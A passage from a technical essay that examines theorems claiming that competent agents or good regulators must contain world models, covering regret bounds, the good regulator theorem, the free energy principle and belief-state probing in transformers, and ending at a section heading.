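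The observer also has to know that the agent is competent. If the robot wrongly believes that the door opens on 40 per cent of pushes and bets accordingly, the procedure returns a figure near 0.4. Richens and colleagues build on this to show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, accurate or not, if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. But this second result assumes that the agent has a model.

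The observer must also know the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues compare their method, which infers the environment from an agent's policy and goal, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from the policy and a model of the environment. According to *Math for AI safety*, no one can recover both the goal and the environment from behaviour without further assumptions. For example, someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain or may simply like umbrellas.

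Transition probabilities also contain less information than the causal model of the 2024 theorem. Suppose that each state of a room includes both its temperature and the reading on its thermometer. An agent can pursue any goal in this room if it knows how likely each action is to lead from one combination to another. Unless someone might tamper with the thermometer, the agent doesn't need to know whether the temperature determines the reading or the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

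Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is correct if it means that no agent can meet the theorem's standard without acquiring the information in a world model. It doesn't follow that engineers must build an explicit model or train the agent to make predictions, because a program that learns only which actions work could acquire the same information in the process. Richens and colleagues call information acquired this way an implicit world model.

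### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The observer notes which signal the robot is more likely to give. Random choices make the estimate less accurate. With P = 0.7, a regret of 0.1 and 50 pushes, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.113, compared with the original bound of 0.068 for a deterministic agent at the same depth.

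The regret must also stay below 0.5. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between beeping and flashing can succeed half the time on every bet. No policy can have a success rate above 1, so the robot's regret is at most 0.5, yet its signals contain no information about the door.

Cifuentes also proved that his result holds under partial observability, even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot that can't tell where it is can wander through the building at random, and it will eventually push the door ten times. The door behaves as it always does. Because the goal has no deadline, no other method of reaching the door has a better chance of success, so the robot needs knowledge only for its first signal.

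Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the hidden world. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The result therefore formally covers partial observability but doesn't apply to an agent that has to find its way with limited information.

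Cifuentes's last theorem uses simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences of success and failure. The original theorem assumes competence at goals with any number of alternatives, such as "exactly five openings in ten pushes", which 252 different sequences satisfy. In the simpler version, the robot might have to choose between making the door open on three pushes in a row and making it fail on one push. If the door has a 0.7 chance of opening on each push, the chances are 0.343 and 0.3, so the robot should choose the three openings. If the first option required four openings, its chance would be only 0.24, so the robot should choose the one failure. An observer can infer from these two choices that the door's probability of opening is between 0.682 and 0.724. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

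Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, relaxed the assumptions in a different way. Their theorem covers only afforded actions, which are those likely to have their intended result in a given state. Picking up a block is afforded when a robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. The theorem also allows the agent to exceed its regret limit on some tasks. Suppose the agent falls short of the best chance of success by more than 0.1 on at most one task in ten. Then, for tasks of depth 100, the probability that an estimate is wrong by more than 0.155 is at most 1.5 per cent.

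This calculation requires failures on different tasks to be independent. That is a strong assumption, because a robot with a poor grip will probably fail at many related tasks together. In their experiments, Khetarpal and colleagues prompted a language model to predict what would happen to blocks on a table, and compared planning with all actions to planning with only the afforded ones. With three blocks, the restricted planner completed the task in five steps on average, while the unrestricted one didn't complete it within ten. This is evidence that partial models help with planning, but the researchers didn't recover a model from an agent's policy.

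### Average regret

Nayebi replaced the worst-case limit on regret with a limit on the average, and allowed policies to be random. He starts with a single bet. The agent has to say whether an event will happen, and it succeeds if it is right. Let p be the probability of the event, m the distance between p and one half, and w the probability that the agent makes the wrong bet. Then

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

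If p is 0.8, then m is 0.3 and the fraction is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. With a regret of 0.03, w is at most 0.03/0.75 = 0.04, so the agent makes the wrong bet at most 4 per cent of the time. At that rate it wins with probability 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.776, which is 97 per cent of the best possible 0.8 and so matches the regret of 0.03.

Regret constrains the agent much less when the event's probability p is close to one half. If p is 0.52, the same regret of 0.03 allows the wrong bet 39 per cent of the time, because the wrong bet wins almost as often as the right one. Nayebi's theorems therefore depend on confident bets, in which p differs from one half by at least some margin γ.

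For fully observed environments, Nayebi uses either-or goals like those about the swing door. The observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than r" over all values of r to estimate the median number of successes. If the average regret over all transitions and all values of r is 0.03, each bet covers n = 1,000 attempts, and the margin is 0.25, then his bound on the average error is about 0.1, plus a small term proportional to 1/n.

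This helps to explain why the procedure worked in the earlier experiment even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But a low average error can hide serious gaps. In an environment with 2,000 transition probabilities, an agent could be completely wrong about twenty of them and add at most 0.01 to the average error, even if one of the twenty concerned the only exit from a burning building.

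### Predictions when the state is hidden

Under partial observability, an agent's choices may not isolate any single transition probability. The agent's chance of success is a mixture over all the hidden states that fit what it has seen, and different hidden worlds can produce the same mixture. Nayebi therefore asks whether the agent can predict its future observations. He describes these predictions through tests, each consisting of a series of actions and a possible result, such as "turn left, push, and see a lit room". The probabilities of all the results make up the agent's predictive state. A predictive world model is then any mechanism inside the agent that can at least approximately determine these probabilities.

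An agent with low average regret must usually choose the right side of confident bets about such tests. But its choices don't necessarily reveal the probabilities. At even odds, an agent should bet that a door will open whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructed two environments, each with four hidden states, in which an optimal agent makes the same even-odds bets after a certain history, although the probabilities differ. An observer can't tell from these bets which environment the agent is in.

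The observer can obtain the probabilities by varying the odds. In each threshold bet, the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and the event has a probability of 0.73. An agent with no regret bets on the event when the lottery's chance is 0.65 or lower, which is seven of the ten cases, and enters the lottery in the other three. The observer therefore estimates the probability as 7/10.

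With K thresholds and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of these readings is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten thresholds and no regret, this limit is 0.0025, so the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises the limit on the typical error to 0.15. More thresholds would hardly lower it, because nearly all of it comes from the regret.

Each series of threshold bets reveals the probability for one test, so an observer needs another series for each further prediction. Nayebi shows that, under extra conditions, a finite set of tests also reveals how predictions should change after each action and observation, which gives the observer something closer to a working model than to a list of answers. The main condition is that the new predictions are a linear function of the old ones.

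Even a complete set of transition probabilities isn't generally enough to answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the recovery rate for a disease is 50% with a drug and 50% without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. Both cases give the same probabilities, so the probabilities don't show whether a patient who recovered with the drug would have recovered without it. Nayebi proves that an agent's bets aren't generally enough to answer such questions either, even if the agent is optimal. The exception is a deterministic world, where anyone who knows the transitions knows exactly what each action would do.

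### What the memory must keep apart

Nayebi's memory theorem concerns two histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite confident bets. For example, the robot's building might have two corridors that look identical. The door at the end of one is unlocked 80 per cent of the time, and the door at the end of the other only 20 per cent of the time. The robot can't see which corridor it is in, but it could remember which way it turned.

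If the robot's memory is in the same state in both corridors, it must bet on "unlocked" with the same probability, q, in both. It then makes the wrong bet with probability 1 − q in the first corridor and q in the second. Its regret in each corridor is 0.75 times the probability of a wrong bet, so the average regret over the two corridors is 0.75 × (1 − q + q)/2 = 0.375, whatever q is.

In general, suppose that an evaluation draws pairs of histories and a test at random. Let A be the probability that the agent's memory merges the two histories although the test calls for opposite bets with a margin of at least γ. The average regret is then at least

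A × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.3, an agent that merges such histories in a tenth of these cases must have an average regret of at least 0.0375. An agent with a regret of 0.03 must therefore merge them in less than a tenth of these cases. As regret approaches zero, the agent can no longer use the same memory state for histories that require opposite confident bets.

This is a numerical counterpart to the first half of Wentworth's proof, and it doesn't require perfect performance. It is also a weak structural claim, since it implies that something inside the robot must differ between the two corridors, but not that the difference is a probability or a map. A robot that records its whole history also satisfies the theorem. Nayebi shows that if two agents make no unnecessary distinctions and their regret approaches zero on the same evaluation, their memory states match one to one after relabelling.

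Nayebi draws two further conclusions that need more caution. The first is that tests in separate groups select for "informational modularity". The proof shows that memory must keep the distinctions each group of tests requires, but a memory without separate modules could do this. The second is that agents facing different regimes need persistent variables that resemble basic functions of emotion. The theorem requires memory to register a change of regime only when the change reverses a confident bet, so a switch labelled "summer" or "winter" would be enough. He says he makes no claim about feelings.

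### Why a constant response no longer succeeds

Under the 1970 theorem, the nailed door counted as a model of the weather because one fixed response succeeded at the only task. Richens and colleagues object to calling this a model, and don't regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence that an agent has one. The range of goals they use rules out constant responses. A robot that always beeps does well when r is high, but when r is 0 it succeeds only if the door stays shut on all ten pushes. The chance of that is about six in a million, whereas a robot that flashes is almost certain to succeed.

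For single bets, Nayebi explicitly assumes that the evaluation includes a certain share of confident "yes" cases and a certain share of confident "no" cases. Without this condition, every event could have a probability of 0.9, and an agent that always answers "yes" would have no regret and need no information about its situation. If half the events have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, always answering "yes" gives a regret of zero on the first half and 0.89 on the second, for an average of 0.44.

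Both methods close the loophole by changing the task, not just the definition of a model. They don't show that a thermostat or a wine cellar needs a model. An agent with a narrow task can still succeed with a constant response.

### Do the goals already presuppose the model?

The most obvious objection is that setting these goals is close to asking for the model directly. Someone who can say for every r whether a door will open more than r times in ten has more or less stated its probability of opening. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) make this criticism in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, the retitled version of their paper on optimal policies. They write that the class of goals "feels unnatural" and that succeeding at it is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities.

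Richens and colleagues raise a similar worry about methods used to look for world models inside neural networks. Some of these methods require an agent to adapt consistently when a researcher alters its internal representation of the world. Richens and colleagues argue that this requirement nearly amounts to assuming a causal model and so risks circular reasoning.

Their own theorem isn't circular in the strict sense. It assumes that the agent succeeds, which an observer can measure without knowing what is inside the agent, and getting from success to probabilities requires a proof. They note that the proof uses only n either-or goals for each transition, and they expect that other sets of tasks would work too. But the objection does make the result less surprising. The theorem shows that an agent must know the door's probability to win bets about the door, but not that it must know this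 to deliver parcels.

The same point weakens Richens and colleagues' suggestion that animals would have needed world models if they had to solve either-or navigation problems without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure meant death. An animal choosing between two paths does have to compare their risks, but a few such choices may require only a ranking, like the robot's choice between two corridors, rather than the fine comparisons that reveal a probability. Nayebi accepts the general point that no theorem can show that an agent has to make a distinction if none of its goals depends on it.

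Harwood and colleagues therefore ask how much an agent must know to pursue one ordinary goal. Their agent sees the state of its environment and maximises the total or average of a reward that depends on the state. An observer initially treats all sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. If the environment has N states and the agent has m actions, learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly N log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

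The proof relies on symmetry. With three states and two actions, there are eight policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of the two actions in one state also swaps the best action in that state, so each policy is optimal in one eighth of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal rules out the other seven eighths, which gives 3 bits of information.

For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, as in the earlier experiment, the total is 46 bits. No policy of this kind could provide more, since it consists of 20 choices among 5 actions. A complete model would require 1,900 independent probabilities, so a policy for one reward determines only a very coarse model.

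The result measures what an observer learns about the environment from the agent's policy, and even a constant policy is informative. In the small example, two of the eight policies take the same action in every state, yet each provides 3 bits, as the other six do. Someone told that a nailed door was the best policy for a wine cellar would likewise learn something about the cellar, but nothing about today's weather. The calculation requires the policy to be exactly optimal.

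A different objection, raised by Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *World Models in Pieces*, is that no realistic agent satisfies the assumption of uniformly low regret. They prove that if an agent is suboptimal and chooses its actions deterministically from the current state and the goal, then for every regret limit below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which the agent exceeds that limit. This can happen when small losses compound. For example, if a robot does 1 per cent worse than the best policy at each of 300 sub-goals, and the losses multiply, its chance of success is about 5 per cent of the best policy's.

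This makes one consequence of the 2025 theorem less useful, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which fixes a maximum goal depth and allows agents to use their full history. In principle, an observer can get an arbitrarily accurate model by setting deeper and deeper goals, as long as the agent's regret stays within a fixed limit below 1. But as the goals get deeper, the agents that Lu and colleagues describe will eventually exceed that limit.

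Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, since success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. If the agent's regret is at most 0.05 on goals of depth 50 about a transition with a probability of 0.7, their bound on the error is 0.023. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. An engineer who knows the environment can use the procedure to find where an agent is reliable, but it can't recover an unknown probability from the agent's choices.

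There is some evidence that agents trained on a few ordinary goals also acquire detailed models. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), researchers trained an agent to move the fingertip of a simulated two-joint arm to just four target positions, then extracted a model of the arm's motion. A new policy trained entirely within this model performed almost optimally on all three tasks they tried. Agents that performed better also tended to have more accurate models.

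This experiment partly answers the complaint about unnatural goals, since reaching for a point is an ordinary task. But the researchers extracted the model from the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each action, which contain much more information than its choices. Two agents can make all the same choices while assigning them very different values, so an observer who sees only the choices may not be able to recover the same model.

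## Does the model belong to the regulator or to its observer?

An observer who recovers a world model from an agent's choices hasn't shown that the agent uses it. The model may exist only in the observer's description. Philosophers and biologists argued about this long before the recent theorems, mostly over machines that regulate well but don't seem to contain a model.

### Regulation without a model?

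Virgo and colleagues cite two apparent counterexamples to the title of the 1970 paper. The first is an imaginary vehicle described by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, in which a few wires connect light sensors directly to motors. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the sensor nearer a lamp makes the far wheel turn faster and the vehicle steers towards the lamp. Nothing in the vehicle records where the lamp is. The second is an agent controlled by a small neural network, which Randall Beer designed using simulated evolution. The agent caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds, telling them apart by moving back and forth beneath them.

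The most disputed example is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) describes how it works. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage starts to close the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

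This regulation is good but not perfect. In their equations, the engine's steady speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its load, so a load 21 per cent heavier slows the engine by 9 per cent. The internal model principle would lead us to expect this error, because the governor has no integrator.

In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that a mind need not be a kind of computer. A computational governor would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. Watt's governor has no such separate steps. The angle of its arms and the speed of the flywheel affect each other simultaneously, and van Gelder thought this relationship too intricate to call representation. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because it varies with the speed and the valve responds to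 the angle.

*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist Bechtel's view mainly because the governor's parts all act on each other by force. This can't settle the matter, since the parts of a computer also act on each other physically. Van Gelder and Bechtel agreed about how the governor works but disagreed about what counts as a representation. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg therefore separate the question of whether the governor contains a representation from whether describing it as if it did helps a scientist. They think the claim that it contains one is hard to defend.

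### Two machines and a good set

Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem about this second kind of description. It covers every good regulator, including those Conant and Ashby had to exclude as needlessly complex, but it uses a different definition of a model.

The theorem treats the agent and its environment as two machines. At each step:

1. The agent's state, x, determines its action.
2. The action and the environment's state, y, determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading.
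3. The reading and x determine the agent's next state.

The pair (x, y) therefore determines the next pair. An observer chooses a good set, G, of pairs that count as success. The goal may concern the environment, such as a room's temperature, or the agent itself, such as its body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset, F, that the two machines never leave once they are in it.

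A thermostat with two states, "on" and "off", is a simple example. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor then reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "fine" at 20, and "hot" at 21 or above. The thermostat switches on after "cold", switches off after "hot", and stays as it is after "fine". If G contains every pair with a temperature from 19 to 21, the machines can go round this cycle for ever:

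| Heater now | Temperature now | Next temperature | Reading | Next heater state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19° | 20° | fine | on |
| on | 20° | 21° | hot | off |
| off | 21° | 20° | fine | off |
| off | 20° | 19° | cold | on |

These four pairs form F. Two other pairs are in G but not in F. For instance, if the heater is on at 21 degrees, the room reaches 22 before the heater switches off. The definition requires only that regulation succeeds from some starting point, so the thermostat is a good regulator.

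### Reading beliefs off the thermostat

The observer can now attribute a belief to each of the agent's states. The belief B(x) is the set of environment states that occur together with x in F:

B(x) = {y : (x, y) is in F}.

The thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19 or 20 degrees when it is on, and 20 or 21 degrees when it is off.

These beliefs change as a careful person's would, except that the thermostat can forget some of what the evidence shows. Someone who knows that the heater is on and that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees can predict that it will next be at 20 or 21. If the reading is then "hot", the temperature must be 21. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, 20 or 21, includes the correct temperature. If the reading is "fine", the person can conclude that the temperature is exactly 20, but the thermostat stays on and its belief is still 19 or 20. Virgo and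 colleagues allow an agent's new belief to be vaguer than the evidence justifies, as long as it includes every possibility that the evidence leaves open.

In the general case, suppose the agent is in state x and the environment is in a state y in B(x). By definition, the pair (x, y) is in F. Because the machines never leave F, the next pair, (x′, y′), is also in F, so y′ belongs to B(x′). The agent's next belief therefore includes the environment's next state, whatever the environment does. The argument also works in reverse, so if the beliefs always update consistently, the machines never leave F.

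For each x, the observer likewise lists the environment states that would count as success. F lies within G exactly when every belief lies within the corresponding list. When this holds, the agent always believes, in its own terms, that its goal is met, and its actions are consistent with expecting this to continue.

This notion of belief is richer than the one in the earlier Bayesian reading of the internal model principle, because sensor readings now affect what the agent believes. The two beliefs overlap at 20 degrees. The agent also doesn't have to observe its environment fully. However, the theorem covers what is possible, not how likely it is, and applies only to deterministic machines that move in separate steps. Virgo and colleagues don't think the extension to random behaviour is obvious.

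The consistency requirement also doesn't constrain new beliefs when something happens that the current beliefs rule out. If someone opens a window and the reading is "cold" while the heater is on, no temperature in the thermostat's prediction fits the reading, so any new belief counts as consistent.

### What the observer chooses

Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer has to make three choices: where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it achieves this. The third includes the choice of F. Suppose a different observer is content with any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees. The largest possible F then has eight pairs, and the thermostat, with its wiring unchanged, now believes that the temperature is between 18 and 21 when it is on and between 19 and 22 when it is off.

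This approach draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. A person playing against a chess computer may expect it to protect its queen because it "wants" to win, without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett thought such descriptions work only where there is a real pattern in the behaviour, so they aren't arbitrary. Virgo and colleagues likewise regard the pattern that makes an interpretation possible as a real property of the system, although no one has to adopt the interpretation. If the thermostat's wires were crossed, so that it switched on after "hot", the room would drift out of the good range from any starting point. There would then be no F, and so no beliefs of this kind to attribute.

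The theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief the theorem attributes to it is always the whole of F, meaning that the door is somewhere in the range that counts as success. Virgo and colleagues call this unchanging model trivial. At the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects one by one. The beliefs attributed to the detective would change with each discovery and reflect real knowledge of the case. Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agents fall between these extremes, because they rely partly on their own states and partly on how their surroundings respond to them. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin with a model.

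The doorstop example represents the theorem more accurately than the 1970 title does, but it also shows how little one learns from the theorem alone. An agent can have at most as many distinct beliefs as it has states, and the proof doesn't guarantee more than one. Saying that an agent regulates is also equivalent to saying that it can be interpreted as believing that its goal is met. Anyone who has found F already knows everything that the beliefs contain. The observer also supplies the knowledge that heating raises the temperature by a degree, which is needed to check the updates, while the thermostat never works out what will happen next.

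Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to make the observer less important. One could study every possible boundary, goal and interpretation at once, or devise a measure of how good each one is. One could also follow biologists who treat self-maintenance as an organism's most basic goal, and let G contain the states in which the system still exists. A bacterium would then have a goal that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but an observer would still have to decide where the bacterium ends and choose among the possible sets F.

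### Information shared by world and regulator

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Giulio Ruffini tries to measure how much of the world's structure a regulator carries, without interpreting its states as beliefs. He uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a single object instead of averaging over a probability distribution. The complexity K(z) of a record z is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a thousand zeros, but printing the results of a thousand coin tosses usually takes a program about as long as the record itself.

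Ruffini treats the world, W, and the regulator, R, as two programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps and produce a record of outcomes. The information they share is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

which is the number of bits saved by describing the two together. The regulator contains a model of the world, by his definition, if M(W:R) is greater than zero. To measure success, he compares the record with the regulator on and with its signals set to zero:

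Δ = K(record when off) − K(record when on).

The regulator is good if Δ is positive, so that switching it on makes the record simpler.

His main theorem concerns which pair of programs probably produced the record. Each program starts with a probability of 2 to the power of minus its length, so shorter explanations are more likely. Once the record is known, the probability of a particular pair is about 2 to the power K(record when on) − K(W,R). The world must also be roughly as complex as the record it produces on its own, because anyone who has the program W can generate that record. Combining these facts gives

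P(W, R | record) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. Suppose a room's temperature record takes 1,000 bits with the heater disconnected and 200 with it working, so that Δ is 800. A world and a regulator that share only 700 bits then have a probability of at most C × 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Ruffini's conclusion that a large Δ makes low shared information exponentially unlikely doesn't follow, because the bound applies to each pair separately and there may be a vast number of pairs. For example, a world might print 1,000 random bits unless it receives a stop signal, in which case it prints only zeros. A regulator that always sends the stop signal has a Δ of nearly 1,000, but it shares only a few bits with the world, because M(W:R) can't be much larger than the regulator's program, which is tiny. Any one such world has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as the theorem requires. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰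 of them, one for each sequence of bits, and their combined probability doesn't shrink as the sequences get longer.

An appendix to the paper contains similar cases. In one, the last step of the world's program multiplies its result by the regulator's output, so a regulator that sends zeros makes the record simple however complicated the rest of the world is. Ruffini accepts that simple records from a single episode can't prove that M(W:R) is positive, so he turned to probabilities, but the stop signal shows that the difficulty remains. The difficulty matters for later work such as *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), whose definition of agency builds on the theorem and is meant to cover both cells and language models.

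The theorem also assumes that the world and the regulator are deterministic and that nothing outside them interferes. No program can calculate K for every record, so in practice researchers have to estimate Δ with ordinary file compression. As with H(Z), a steady but bad outcome also scores well on this measure unless someone builds the goal into the record.

Still, defining a model as shared information has some advantages. Ruffini's example is an ordinary on-off thermostat, which has no integrator and so lacks the model that the internal model principle requires for exact regulation. He argues that it nevertheless carries compressed information about the room, for instance that heating raises the temperature and that the room responds slowly. The amount of information two programs share doesn't depend on how anyone interprets them, though it can vary by up to a constant with the choice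 of programming language. But an observer has to decide where the regulator ends and what to record. Sharing information also doesn't show that the regulator uses it, since two copies of the same random file share every bit.

### The free energy principle

The 1970 claim has probably influenced the science of mind most through the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed. The principle starts from the fact that a living thing must stay within a limited range of states to survive. It describes the organism as having a generative model, a set of probabilities for how hidden causes produce what the organism senses. Variational free energy is never lower than the surprise of the sensory input, which is the negative logarithm of the input's probability under the model. In simple cases, free energy amounts to a weighted sum of squared prediction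 errors.

An organism can reduce these errors by changing its estimate of the world or by acting to make the world fit its predictions. The second option is part of what Friston calls active inference. For example, a body with a predicted temperature of 37 degrees can reduce its prediction error in the cold by shivering.

The 1970 proof of the good regulator theorem yields only a function from states to responses. It includes no probabilities for hidden causes and no procedure for reducing errors, so these have to come from the free energy principle's own assumptions. The theorem can seem to provide more because an organism that keeps its temperature steady is a regulator. If every good regulator is a model, the organism must be a model of its surroundings, and free energy then measures how well the model fits. Virgo and colleagues developed their theorem partly to find out what one version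 of the principle means without some of its approximations, but they don't know whether their theorem and that version are precisely related.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg tested the language of active inference on Watt's governor. They wrote down a generative model in which a hidden state of the engine drifts towards a resting value, and the angle of the arms equals that state plus noise. The governor "acts" to reduce the difference between the angle, θ, and its resting value, θ₀. After some simplifying assumptions, they obtained

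rate of change of action = −c(θ − θ₀),

where c is a constant. This is the same as the ordinary equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium. The match is not evidence that the governor makes inferences, because they chose the model's precision, a measure of how little noise it assumes, to make the constants agree.

They reached the same conclusion, calling it a "category mistake" to look for the generative model inside the governor, since the noise terms describe a scientist's uncertainty and not any part of the machine. Similarly, an electron obeys Coulomb's law without calculating its distance from other electrons. They also pointed out that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment it controls.

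In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues make a related criticism of how the literature draws an organism's boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates others statistically. Suppose a burglar or a cat can set off an alarm by moving. Once you know that something moved, learning that it was the cat tells you nothing more about whether the alarm went off, so the movement is part of the blanket between the cat and the alarm. Statisticians use such blankets to simplify their models, but writers on the free energy principle often identify them with real boundaries, such as a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues compare this to mistaking the contour lines on a map for features of the landscape.

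Their main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles drift in a "primordial soup". He selected the eight most densely connected particles as the inside of an organism and then found their blanket, which looked like a membrane. The analysis counted only electrochemical influences between particles and ignored the other forces in the simulation. A different threshold for what counts as a connection would have produced a different network. The boundary therefore depended partly on the analyst's choices, as it does in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, but Friston's readers often took it to be a fact about the soup.

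*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), one of the critical papers, argues that a thinker has to represent its own boundary to work out the consequences of its actions. The Markov blanket then depends on the agent as observer, whereas some other critics put the observer outside the agent. In *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, Kiefer and Hohwy reply to Bruineberg and colleagues from the realist side.

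### Being a model and having one

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, propose a compromise that distinguishes being a model from having one. Watt's governor is a model of its environment only to an outside observer. A brain that predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors is better described as having a model, which might explain abilities such as imagination and thinking about what could have happened. They regard the difference as one of degree. A scientist may begin with a description chosen purely for convenience and gradually add claims about the mechanism.

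Virgo and colleagues consider an attributed model enough for a general theory of regulation. Such a model can be attributed to a bacterium or a robot without requiring anything that resembles a stored map. It is also compatible with an explanation in terms of physical forces, because the beliefs come from the same dynamics. They describe their result as "has a model", but admit that in Seth's terms it might be closer to "is a model", because so much depends on the observer.

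*From Maps to Metabolism* requires much more of a model. The model must actively cause the organism's behaviour, anticipate events, and be part of the metabolism that keeps the organism alive. On this view, an observer can't add meaning and purpose afterwards. A thermostat doesn't qualify because its target matters only to the owner of the house, whereas a cell dies if it stops regulating itself. These requirements are reasonable for a theory of consciousness, the paper's subject, but too strict for a general definition of a model. They would exclude a weather forecasting program, which predicts storms very well but has no metabolism.

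Seth and colleagues offer a more practical test. The hypothesis that a system has a model is justified if it leads to predictions that no one would have made without it. Treating the governor as a Bayesian agent fails this test because it leads to the equation that engineers already had. The computer that controlled the heated room would pass. If it has a model of the walls, tampering with its stored figure for heat loss should alter its choices in every kind of weather where the difference matters. The card would fail because changing one of its lines would alter the setting for only one kind of weather.

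## Do trained neural networks form such models?

Researchers can tamper with neural networks in this way because they can read and change every number inside one. Most of the relevant studies examine transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters, and predicts the next one. At each position, a series of layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. The theorems predict what these activations should contain only if the network performs almost optimally and faces varied tasks, pressure to compress or a need for memory. Few of the networks described below met more than one or two of these conditions.

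### The posterior inside a transformer

A hidden Markov model generates tokens as it moves at random between hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of such models. One of them, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own letter. The state stays the same nine times in ten, and 85 per cent of tokens are the current state's letter. Someone who knows these rules and sees an A first should give state A a probability of 0.85. If a B follows, the probabilities become 0.36 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for C. Each set of three probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

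The network received only the letters. Shai and colleagues calculated the correct posterior for every input, then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the network's 64 final-layer activations that best approximated it. These sums reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to a fifth of the inputs also approximated the posteriors well for the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs and refitted the regression, the fitted sums showed no structure.

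In Mess3, the posterior can be calculated from the next-token probabilities, so the network might have stored only its next prediction. In other sources, two histories can give the same next-token probabilities but different posteriors. Suppose a source repeats the pattern "0, 1, coin toss", and a reader starts at an unknown point. After 0 and 1, the next token is the coin toss, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After 1 and 0, the two are also equally likely, because the reader can't tell which part of the pattern comes next. But if the next token is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A memory that merged the two cases would predict the next token equally well, but after a 0 it could not tell which token must follow. Nayebi's memory theorem concerns histories like these, which call for opposite confident bets.

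Shai and colleagues tested this with a source called RRXOR, which repeatedly emits the results of two coin tosses and then a token that shows whether they differed. It has 36 possible posteriors, many with the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations of these posteriors closely matched the distances between the posteriors (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The posterior was spread over several layers, and the regression recovered it only from all of them together.

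A recurrent network carries everything forward in one memory state, so it has to keep such distinctions to predict optimally. A transformer can access the earlier tokens directly, so it has less need for memory. This transformer also had far more activations than it needed to represent a few probabilities, and its only task was to predict the next token. It came closest to meeting the condition of near-optimal performance, and the fit improved during training as its predictions approached the optimum. Even optimal performance doesn't guarantee this result, because Rick Goldstein hand-built a transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the posterior linearly.

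Shai and colleagues didn't test how the network calculates the posterior. A 2025 follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, found that a transformer's attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions, carry out a restricted form of Bayesian updating in parallel. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that the activations should form a pattern like the fractal because sequences that lead to nearby posteriors must lead to similar predictions.

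### Why decoding doesn't show use

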